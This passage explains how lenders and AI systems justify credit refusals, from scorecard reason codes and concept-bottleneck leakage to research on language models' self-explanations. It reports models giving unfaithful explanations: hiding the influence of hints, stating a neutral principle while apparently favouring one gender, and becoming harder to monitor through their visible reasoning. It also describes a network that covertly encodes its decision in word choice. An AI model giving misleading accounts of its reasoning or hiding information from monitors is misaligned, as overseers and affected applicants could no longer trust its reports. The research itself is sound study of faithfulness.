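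The specification for the scorecard requires 90% of readers to pick out the applications that the lender would approve. That test needs a control group that sees the decision but no explanation. Many people would guess without help that fewer missed payments improve an application, so the lender should not attribute all their correct answers to the explanation.

### How the comparison cases decide the result

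A tester can make almost any explanation of the scorecard look useless or perfect by choosing which altered applications to use. If the tester changes only the example applicant's income or account age, one at a time, the lender refuses every version. The observer can then predict every decision without an explanation, so no explanation can improve the result. But with balances at 50% and an income of 40,000, the applicant would score 62 and get the loan, although neither change is enough alone. A list of single changes does not show this, so an explanation that worked perfectly on the first seven cases can fail on this one.

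Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for choosing cases badly. Tests that vary only one factor cannot show whether an explanation captures how factors combine. Edits written by a language model can produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent patients. If the second case is too different from the first, the observer needs information that the explanation was not meant to provide. In one example, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. Predicting its answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

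They solved this by taking both cases from real records that differ in at most two features, and by including a mix of outcomes. Over 7,000 such pairs, the explanations of all 18 models they tested gave a positive normalised gain, between 11 and 37%. In a further experiment with one model, the normalised gain fell steadily as they allowed the cases to differ more. A lender should therefore decide in advance how much the cases may differ, and report results separately for each level of difference.

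How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as observers. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker ones by 11 to 12 percentage points and that of the two stronger ones by only about 5. Without an explanation, the weaker observers often predicted a changed decision where there was none, so part of their gain came from correcting this error. Despite these average gains, between 5 and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong answer. None of these results shows that a refused applicant would understand the same text.

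### The dispute over language models' self-explanations

In July 2026 Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the self-explanations of language models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier identified three assumptions behind such tests, and the position paper argues that language models break each of them:

- *Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.* A language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it receives the same input twice. A single run is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning.
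- *A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.* Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and so can asking it for an explanation. A decision that changes after an edit may have nothing to do with the factor that the tester meant to change.
- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.* A language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may go on finding a sentiment in a text after the tester has removed every word that expressed one, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks odd.

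These objections are not equally damaging. Testers can meet the first by running each case several times. They can reduce the second by making edits that should not matter, such as removing commas, and measuring how often decisions change anyway. The third is partly an argument for testing because, as the paper acknowledges, if a decision stays the same without the words said to explain it, the test may have caught an unfaithful explanation.

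The paper contains no experiments, and a footnote sets simulatability aside as a concept rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Yet part of the criticism does not apply to the prediction tests that Mayne and colleagues had published that February, which delete nothing, use real cases and do not assume that factors contribute independently. Mayne and colleagues also measured how far inconsistent answers limit the score. For one model, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with its explanations, so inconsistency accounted for only some of the shortfall. Rewording the prompt made little difference, although they checked this with only one model and three datasets. The tests still rely on a weaker form of the second assumption, that a model applies the same criteria to two similar cases.

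Herrewijnen and colleagues also make the more basic claim that a language model has no access to the process that produced its decision, so its explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. Mayne and colleagues tested a version of this claim by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had reached the same decision, such as GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5. The models' own explanations were better for prediction in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This is evidence that self-explanations contain some information that another model lacks, but the advantage is small.

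### Why a correct prediction does not prove the cause

The replacement explanations produced normalised gains of 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the models' own. They came from models of another family, which took no part in the decisions and could not report what happened inside the models that did. Most of the predictive value must therefore have another source, probably that models with similar training weigh similar factors in similar ways. Siegel and colleagues raise the same possibility about mention tests. If a task has one natural solution and the model is competent, an explanation that sounds right to people will also match the model's behaviour, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

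*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a general form of this objection. As Cheah and colleagues summarise it, many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not the mechanism behind them. Cheah and colleagues accept that the influence they observe is a proxy for the model's internal computation.

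Suppose a lender's neural network refuses people because of their postcode, and everyone from those postcodes in the test data also has high card balances. An explanation that attributes the refusals to the balances will predict every decision correctly. Testers can show that it is false by including people with high balances from other postcodes. But testing more cases does not always reveal a false explanation. A programmer could replace the scorecard with a table that lists the decision for each of the 54 combinations. Every letter about lost points would predict the decisions as well as before, although the new program does not add up points.

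An applicant who wants to know what to change is no worse off if the lender uses the table. In the postcode example, however, the applicant could pay off the cards and be refused again, and a regulator looking for discrimination would not learn that postcode played any part. European law also requires the lender to describe the procedure it "actually applied", and a good prediction score does not establish that an explanation does this. With the scorecard, a tester can find out by reading the program.

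## Building models whose reasons are part of the computation

Anyone can read the scorecard's reasons directly from its program. Designers have tried to keep this property in larger models by making the explanation a step in the calculation. The explanation covers the whole calculation in a scorecard, but only the last step in the largest language model of this kind.

### Reason codes from a scorecard

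To calculate reason codes from a scorecard, a lender works out how many points each factor cost the applicant:

points lost on a factor = points available − points earned

The table shows this calculation for the example applicant and a second calculation that compares the applicant with an average. The averages are invented.

| Factor | Available | Earned | Lost against the maximum | Average applicant earns | Shortfall against the average |
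|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 25 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 15 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Income | 15 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| Total | 90 | 40 | 50 | 61 | 21 |

The losses relative to the maximum add up to 50, the difference between 90 and the applicant's 40. A letter with two reasons would list the card balances first and the missed payment second.

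The order of the reasons is reversed when the applicant is compared with the average applicant. Most applicants in this example have no missed payments and earn nearly full points on that factor, whereas high card balances are common. Both calculations are accurate, but the first measures how far the applicant is from a perfect score and the second measures how far the applicant is from the average. If the letter gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which baseline the lender chose.

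The official commentary on Regulation B lets the lender choose the baseline. Both of its examples use averages, either over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark, but other methods are allowed if they give substantially similar results. A lender that measures against the maximum should therefore check how often its ranking of reasons differs from the rankings those averages produce. But averages shift as the pool of applicants changes, so the same applicant could receive a different first reason next year even if the scorecard stayed the same. The lender therefore needs to record the baseline along with the reasons.

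### Additive models and rule lists

The scorecard is a simple additive model, which has the general form

score = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>k</sub>)

Here *b* is a starting value and each function *f* converts one factor into points. In a scorecard the functions are bands that people can set by hand, while other additive models use curves that a program fits to past loans. Reason codes work the same way in both, because the points for a factor depend on that factor alone.

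The subtraction no longer gives each factor a definite share of the loss when factors interact. Suppose the lender deducts 10 further points from anyone who has both a missed payment and balances above 70% of their limits. The applicant's score falls to 30 and the loss rises to 60, but 10 of the lost points belong to neither factor separately. If the lender assigns them to the missed payment, the two factors tie at 25 points each. If it splits them equally, the balances account for 30 points and the missed payment for 20. The program doesn't determine which division is right, so the lender has to adopt a convention. If there are only a few such pairs, the letter could list each combination as a separate reason. A model with thousands of them is no longer usefully transparent, even though every step is still arithmetic.

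A rule list checks conditions in a fixed order and applies the first rule that matches. One such list might refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, then refuse anyone with balances above 70%, and approve everyone else. The second rule refuses the example applicant, so that rule is the reason. Strictly, the full explanation is that the first rule did not apply and the second did. This hardly matters in a list of two rules, but an applicant refused by the fortieth rule would need to know about the 39 before it.

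### The dispute over accuracy

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models whose reasons are part of the computation, rather than opaque models with post hoc explanations. If a post hoc explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. If it is simpler than the model, it must be wrong about some cases, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

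Elton reports and disputes Rudin's view that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. In many fields, the best systems are all deep neural networks. Even heavily compressed models that do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, need at least 100,000 adjustable numbers. Elton concedes that the trade-off has no rigorous basis but sees plenty of evidence for it in practice.

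Both sides can appeal to the Rashomon effect, the finding that many models that work differently can fit the same noisy data equally well. Rudin's side can argue that this makes it more likely that one of the accurate models is also simple. But the effect also limits what can be learned by explaining an opaque model. Elton cites research on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where equally accurate networks produced different visual explanations even when they differed only in their random starting values. Such an explanation may be true of one network but reveal little about the disease.

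Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of data each side has in mind. The columns in a credit file, such as income, already mean something, whereas a single pixel in a brain scan does not. A lender that decides from a credit file should fit an additive model first, and accept an opaque one only if it does clearly better on loans that neither model has seen. A lender that also reads bank statements and letters is closer to Elton's position, because a person or a program has to turn the text into factors before a scorecard can use it.

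### Certifying algorithms

Interpretable models let a reader follow the calculation, but some algorithms let the reader check the answer without following it. These are called certifying algorithms, and the computer scientists McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer set out their general theory in 2011. With every answer, a certifying algorithm returns a witness, which is evidence that a much simpler program, the checker, can use to confirm that the answer is right.

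Suppose a lender wants to divide its loan officers into two review teams, with no conflict of interest inside either team. We can draw a dot for each officer and a line between any two who have a conflict. The teams are possible if and only if we can colour every dot blue or red so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

The algorithm colours one dot blue, its neighbours red, their uncoloured neighbours blue, and so on. It repeats this in any part of the drawing it has not reached. If every line joins a blue dot to a red one, the answer is yes and the colouring is the witness. The checker goes through the lines once to confirm this.

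If a line joins two dots of the same colour, the answer is no, and the algorithm traces both dots back to the dot where their paths meet. Their distances from that dot are both even or both odd, so the two paths contain an even number of lines in total, and the line between the two ends closes them into a loop with an odd number. This loop is the witness, because colours have to alternate around any loop and an odd loop would return to its first dot with the wrong colour. The smallest example is three officers who all have conflicts with each other. The checker only has to confirm that the lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number.

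In general, the checker tests a condition *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) on the input *x*, the answer *y* and the witness *w*. A short proof shows that *y* is correct whenever *W* holds, and people need to check that proof only once. Nobody has to trust the program that found the answer, so the program may be secret or full of errors. The witness doesn't show how the program worked. For example, an odd loop proves that the division into teams is impossible even if the program found it by guessing.

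A scorecard can produce witnesses too. For the example applicant, the witness would be the four facts, the version of the points table and the points for each fact. The checker looks up the points, adds them and confirms that 40 is below 55. This proves that the lender applied its table correctly to the facts on file, but not that the facts are true, that high balances predict default or that 55 is a sensible pass mark. A table that deducted 20 points for living in certain postcodes would produce equally valid witnesses.

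Whether an applicant should get a loan has no mathematically defined correct answer, unlike whether these officers can form two teams. For the loan decision, a witness can therefore prove only that a stated policy leads to a refusal. If the policy is a neural network, even that proof would not help the applicant, because repeating the arithmetic would not show what had counted against them.

### Networks that weigh factors or select evidence

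The self-explaining neural network, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2018, keeps the additive form but lets the weights vary from case to case:

*f*(*x*) = *θ*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)*h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *θ*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)*h*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)

Each *h* is a concept that the network computes from the input, and each *θ* is the weight of that concept for this particular input. The explanation lists the concepts with their weights. Each applicant in effect has a personal points table. This alone would guarantee very little, because two nearly identical applicants could have completely different tables. Training therefore penalises the network unless the weights stay almost constant when the input changes slightly. Similar applicants should then get similar weights, but only to the extent that training has succeeded.

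In the original self-explaining design, the network also invents its own concepts, so people have to work out afterwards what they mean. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested such a network on knee X-rays. The researchers tried to predict ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, from the network's internal values. The average error was 0.676, hardly better than the 0.680 for an ordinary network, while networks trained on the named features had errors between 0.527 and 0.543.

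Another design splits the network into a selector *s* and a predictor *p*. The selector picks a passage from the text, and the predictor decides from that passage alone:

decision = *p*(*s*(*x*))

A penalty during training keeps the selected passage short. The selector might reduce an applicant's letter of several pages to the sentence "I have been between jobs since March". The predictor receives only that sentence, so the sentence is certain to be enough for the decision, and no removal test is needed.

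However, the selector processes the whole letter. It could learn to pick the word "the" when the rest of the letter points to refusal and "a" when it points to approval, and the predictor could learn to treat the choice of word as a code. A reader would notice such odd passages, but the selector could encode the same information by choosing between two sensible sentences. The quoted sentence would then look like the reason for the decision, even though the predictor was using the code and not the sentence's meaning.

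### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues avoid invented concepts by naming them in advance. Their concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first stage, *g*, turns the input into estimates of the named concepts. The second stage, *f*, makes the decision from those estimates alone. In the knee model, *g* estimates the ten features from the X-ray and *f* grades the arthritis. A lender's *g* might estimate "irregular income" and "missed rent" from bank statements, and its *f* could be a scorecard.

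There are three ways to train the stages. Independent training teaches *f* from the true concept values. Sequential training first trains *g*, then trains *f* on the estimates that *g* produces. Joint training adjusts both stages together to minimise

error in the decision + *λ* × error in the concepts

where a larger *λ* gives more importance to getting the concepts right. Koh and colleagues compared all three with an ordinary network on 36,369 knee X-ray records and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 named attributes such as wing colour.

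| Model | Knee X-rays: average error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. This is probably because radiologists use the ten knee features directly when they assign the grade, so those features contain nearly everything that determines it. If so, the loss of accuracy depends on how completely people can name the features that matter. That may be easier for a lender with a written credit policy than for a birdwatcher.

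A bottleneck also makes counterfactual explanations easy to produce, because anyone can change a concept estimate and run *f* again. A person can correct a wrong estimate the same way. Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes the model's estimate, not the world. If *f* approves an applicant when "irregular income" is switched off, the applicant can't conclude that a steady job would have secured the loan, since a new job might also change other concepts.

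### Leakage

A bottleneck's explanation is only as good as the names of its concepts. *g* usually gives each concept a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and that number can carry information that the name does not express, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

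Suppose *g* scores every applicant with an irregular income above 0.5 for "irregular income" and everyone else below 0.5. The concept is perfectly accurate as a yes-or-no answer. But among the first group, *g* gives 0.9 to applicants from one part of town and 0.6 to those from another, and *f* refuses anyone above 0.8. The letters all cite irregular income, although applicants with equally irregular incomes get different decisions depending on where they live.

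*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

where *y* is the outcome, *c* the true concept values, *ĉ* the model's estimates and *H* the remaining uncertainty. The formula measures how much the estimates reveal about the outcome to someone who already knows the true values. If half the applicants with irregular incomes come from each part of town, knowing that an income is irregular leaves one bit of uncertainty about the decision, as with a coin toss. The model's score removes all of it, so the leakage in this group is one bit.

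Leakage can occur even without joint training, which rewards *g* for passing on anything that helps the decision. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained *g* to recognise only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, and then trained *f* to tell odd digits from even ones. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true concept values were always "no" and could not help. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability *g* assigned to a digit being a 4 depended on how much the digit resembled a 4, and *f* learned to use that resemblance.

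Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the outcome depended on three independent facts, but the model had named concepts for only two. Predictions from the true values of those two could score at most 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third fact. Adding a spare, unnamed concept did not reliably solve the problem. Training the concepts to be uncorrelated did not reliably solve it either, in a separate test, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

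The obvious remedy for leakage is to round every estimate to yes or no before it reaches *f*. Comparing accuracy with and without rounding can also show how much the model relied on leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), from JPMorgan's AI research group, a network reached 99.5% accuracy on one artificial dataset with unrounded concepts and 48.6% with rounded ones. Rounding does not fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can together capture a good deal about the input. Still, a lender can run the comparison with little extra work. The example scorecard already rounds, since balances at 80% and at 95% of their limits both earn zero points.

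A model can also have a low leakage score and still explain its decisions badly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each concept estimate revealed about the outcome than the concept's true value did, in one training run for each of four designs. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and the worst design 0.108. The best scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a more common kind of bypass, in which *f* receives the concepts together with an unnamed summary of the input. Elton suggests checking for such cases by training a separate model to predict the decision from the named attributes alone. If that model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something else.

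### Language models with built-in concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the bottleneck to language models, producing what it calls CB-LLMs. To classify text, the researchers had ChatGPT list 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A separate program scored each text by its similarity to each concept, and a language model learned to reproduce those scores. The last layer adds up the weighted concept scores, so its explanation has the same form as a scorecard's. The table compares the CB-LLM's accuracy with that of an ordinary version of the same language model, RoBERTa-base.

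| Dataset | Ordinary model | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The interpretable model almost matches the ordinary one, but only with a step that Sun and colleagues call concept correction. It sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. For example, "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a positive review that complains about the price gets a score of zero for that concept. The correction therefore leaks the correct answer into the concept scores during training. Without it, the interpretable model trails the ordinary one by about 1 to 5 percentage points, which is probably a fairer estimate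 of the gap.

People preferred the CB-LLM's explanations to those of an earlier design, but this measures plausibility more than faithfulness. In a more informative test, Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price, so the concept was influencing decisions and mostly matched its name.

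Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a model might write about. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed units alongside the few named concepts in a version of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the unnamed units so that a classifier could not recover the named concepts from them. In the DBpedia model, turning up the concept for a topic produced text on that topic 76% of the time with this training, compared with 21% without it.

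Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea on a much larger scale. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It has about 8 billion parameters and was released in February 2026 with, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 that the model discovered for itself. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), explains how it works. Just before the model chooses a word, its internal state *h* is split into three parts:

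*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

*k̂* is the contribution of the named concepts, *û* is the contribution of the unnamed ones, and *ε* is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score for each possible next word is the sum of the scores from the three parts, and *k̂* splits into one contribution for each named concept.

This breakdown is exact because *ε* is defined as the remainder, so the three parts would add up to *h* even if the concepts were meaningless. The important quantity is the size of the remainder. Training sometimes switches *ε* off so that the model learns not to depend on it. In the version trained to follow instructions, the concepts account for 89% of the score on average. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of a prediction anyone could put into words.

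Madsen and colleagues compared the model with others of similar size. The figures are average percentages across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
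| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B beats the older LLaMA 2 but is far behind the stronger models, especially after instruction training, and all of these are well below the best models of late 2026. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap does not show how much interpretability lowers performance. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concepts, and found that the concepts lowered performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew. However, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest of these models and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so extrapolating from these models to Steerling-8B is risky.

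Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still possible, since a concept named "sports" could also encode gender while its numerical contribution remained exact. To limit this, they fed the true concept values to the last layer for part of the training, but by the end the model relied entirely on its own estimates. None of their four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage within a named concept. One measures the overlap between the named and unnamed parts, where lower is better, and it rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

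An outside test gives further reason for caution. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked the model to spot medical emergencies in written cases, then altered the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. This corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, and altering random concepts had a statistically indistinguishable effect. If the named concepts had been the model's reasons, altering them should have had more effect than altering random ones. The test covered only one task, which the model already did poorly, and one way of altering concepts.

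Even without leakage, the breakdown would explain only the last step of the computation. It could attribute the word "refuse" to a concept such as "consumer debt", but not explain how the billions of parameters in earlier layers had produced that concept's value. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that it could. For a lender that has to read documents, a safer design is to have a language model extract only the four facts on the scorecard, sorted into bands, and leave the decision to the points table. The reasons for the decision are then exact, and staff can check the extracted facts against the documents.

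## Using language models that state their own reasons

A points table works only if the lender can list in advance every fact that should count. A lender that wants to consider whatever applicants mention in their letters, such as a divorce, a new job or a disputed bill, may let a language model read the whole application and decide. The model can also write a fluent explanation of each refusal at little extra cost. Before sending these explanations to applicants, the lender needs to know how much they reveal about the decisions, and whether training can make them reveal more.

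### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model can give its reasons before or after it makes a decision. If it writes a chain of thought before the answer, that reasoning can affect the decision, because each new word depends on all the words so far. An explanation requested afterwards is too late to affect the decision. The model reads the application and its own decision, then writes a text that fits both.

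When a model is asked to explain a refusal, nothing ensures that its explanation draws on the computation that led to the refusal. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training, which usually rewards good responses to one prompt at a time, while the refusal and its explanation are responses to two different prompts. A model can therefore learn to give plausible explanations of its decisions without learning to give ones that predict them.

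A chain of thought is also an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, though a more plausible one than an explanation written for users. The model carries out billions of numerical operations to choose each word, but the text shows only the chosen word. The model may already be likely to refuse before it writes any reasoning. When Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction tests with chains of thought in place of explanations written for users, they drew the same conclusions, so a lender can't assume that the chain of thought is more faithful.

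Between 2023 and 2025, researchers mostly studied this problem by adding a hint that suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question, then looking for cases where the model switched to that answer. The hint had clearly influenced those answers, yet the model's stated reasoning often left it out. Mayne and colleagues object that such tests stop working as models improve, since testers have nothing to detect when a model no longer follows the hints. Results with hints also may not carry over to other questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

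Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems than earlier models without writing out their reasoning, and are better at omitting specified content from it when told to.

### How often the stated reasons mislead

In the prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from every model still helped observers predict more accurately on average, and those from the best models removed about a third of the observers' errors. The tests drew on seven public datasets about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas.

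These averages include explanations that misled observers. For the larger models that Mayne and colleagues list, between about 6 and 9% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, compared with 15% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Beyond a modest size, bigger models were not reliably better. For example, the rate was 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.8% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for models from late 2026.

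One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose which of two groups of pedestrians a vehicle would hit. Continuing straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill the women, and the model chose to swerve into the men.

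Under the stated principle, the vehicle would continue straight both times. A preference for sparing women would fit both choices, although one pair of cases cannot prove that the model had that preference. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A regulator looking for discrimination would want to know whether gender mattered, but someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that it did.

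However, most of the misleading explanations do not seem to conceal discrimination. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, a misleading explanation was about 1.4 times as likely if the two cases being compared differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no effect. They conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. If the same is true of loan decisions, the errors will often concern income or missed payments, which are the factors applicants are most likely to act on.

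### Asking for a change that would reverse the decision

A lender can also ask the model for a counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have approved the loan if your card balances had been under 30% of their limits." This is the easiest kind of self-explanation to check, because anyone with access to the model can make the change and run it again.

In 2025 Harry Mayne and other colleagues published *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which judged such explanations unreliable. In September 2026 Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues examined how the results depend on the model's size and the prompt in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models on deciding whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Each model classified a text, made the smallest edit that it expected to reverse its decision,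 and then classified the edited text. The table shows how often the decision changed, averaged over three wordings of the request.

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion) | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

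Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Even so, 6 to 13% of the largest models' edits failed, and an applicant who followed one of those edits would be refused again.

The wording of the request also affected the edits. In one version, the model first listed the words that had caused its decision and then changed only those. These edits were usually smaller than edits made without the list, and more of them fell on passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, but they did not reverse the decision more reliably. A reviewer who judged the explanations by eye would have preferred this version, even though its explanations were no more accurate.

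A successful edit does not prove that the model understands its own decision. In an example from the prompts, a model changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost anyone could predict that this would reverse the classification. The edit also changes all three parts of the description, when changing one might have been enough.

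A lender should test the model's suggested edits before sending the letter. If a model that applied the example scorecard suggested cutting the card balances to 50% of their limits, running it again with that change would show that the applicant was still refused, with 52 points. If a suggestion contains several changes, the lender can undo them one at a time to find out which are necessary. The advice is then based on the model's tested behaviour and doesn't depend on whether its stated reasons for the refusal were correct.

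### Training a model to describe its own computation

This check works only for counterfactuals. To make ordinary explanations more faithful, several groups have tried training. The most direct approach is to determine by experiment what happens inside a model and then train the model to report it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, do this in four steps:

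1. They choose a question about the model. It may be what kind of input activates a certain internal feature, how the output would change if some internal values were different, or how the answer would change without a certain part of the prompt.
2. They find the answer by experiment. For the question about internal values, they run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of". They copy some of the internal values from the second run into the first and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
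3. They train a copy of the model, called the explainer, to state the result in words.
4. They test the explainer on questions that they left out of the training.

After training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, correctly described the full effect of copying internal values in 64% of cases, up from 5%. Its accuracy in describing the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question rose from 9% to 83%. Before training, it predicted a changed answer only 8.6% of the time, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

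The explainer answers only narrow questions in a fixed form, which is much less than an applicant would need to understand why a loan was refused. Its answers are also not quite self-explanations, because Li and colleagues train only a copy of the original model, so the system that explains is no longer identical to the one that decides. They acknowledge this and advise checking the explainer's reports against experiments when the stakes are high.

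### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues train models to give explanations that mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision, which is closer to what an applicant needs. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward.

In one training method, researchers add a phrase such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it to see whether it changed the answer. The model then writes 16 explanations of its answer to the altered question. An explanation receives a reward of 1 if it mentions a phrase that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the explanations that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. The phrase changes the answer in half of the examples,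 so a model that always or never mentions it gets only half the possible reward.

The Phi-CCT score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from near zero to 0.664 on hints of this kind. If the explanations mentioned the phrase half the time, this score would mean about 83% of them treated it correctly. The model scored 0.536 when the insertion was a random word instead of a hint. Qwen3-8B scored 0.607 on hints and 0.404 on random words.

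In a comparison experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the phrase had changed the decision. The models learned to do this about as well. But when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the phrase had not affected them. So a model may be able to detect an influence but still leave it out of its explanation. A lender worried about postcodes should ask the model directly whether the postcode made a difference, as well as checking the letters for postcodes.

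There are two reasons to be careful with the score of 0.664. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which phrases were influential, and they did not check again as the model changed. They point out that some of the improvement may have come from decisions drifting towards those old labels rather than from better disclosure. The skill also transferred poorly from one kind of insertion to another. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints. Training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A lender could train a model to disclose the influences the lender has thought of, but would have little assurance that the model would disclose others.

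### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

Self-CTRL, a training method developed by Pres and colleagues, can change either a model's explanation or its behaviour when the two disagree. Their main experiment concerns which requests a chatbot refuses. One prompt asks Llama 3.1 8B to describe how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. Another gives it an actual request from that category. The model responds to each prompt without seeing its response to the other. A panel of language models then scores whether its response to the request follows the rule it stated.

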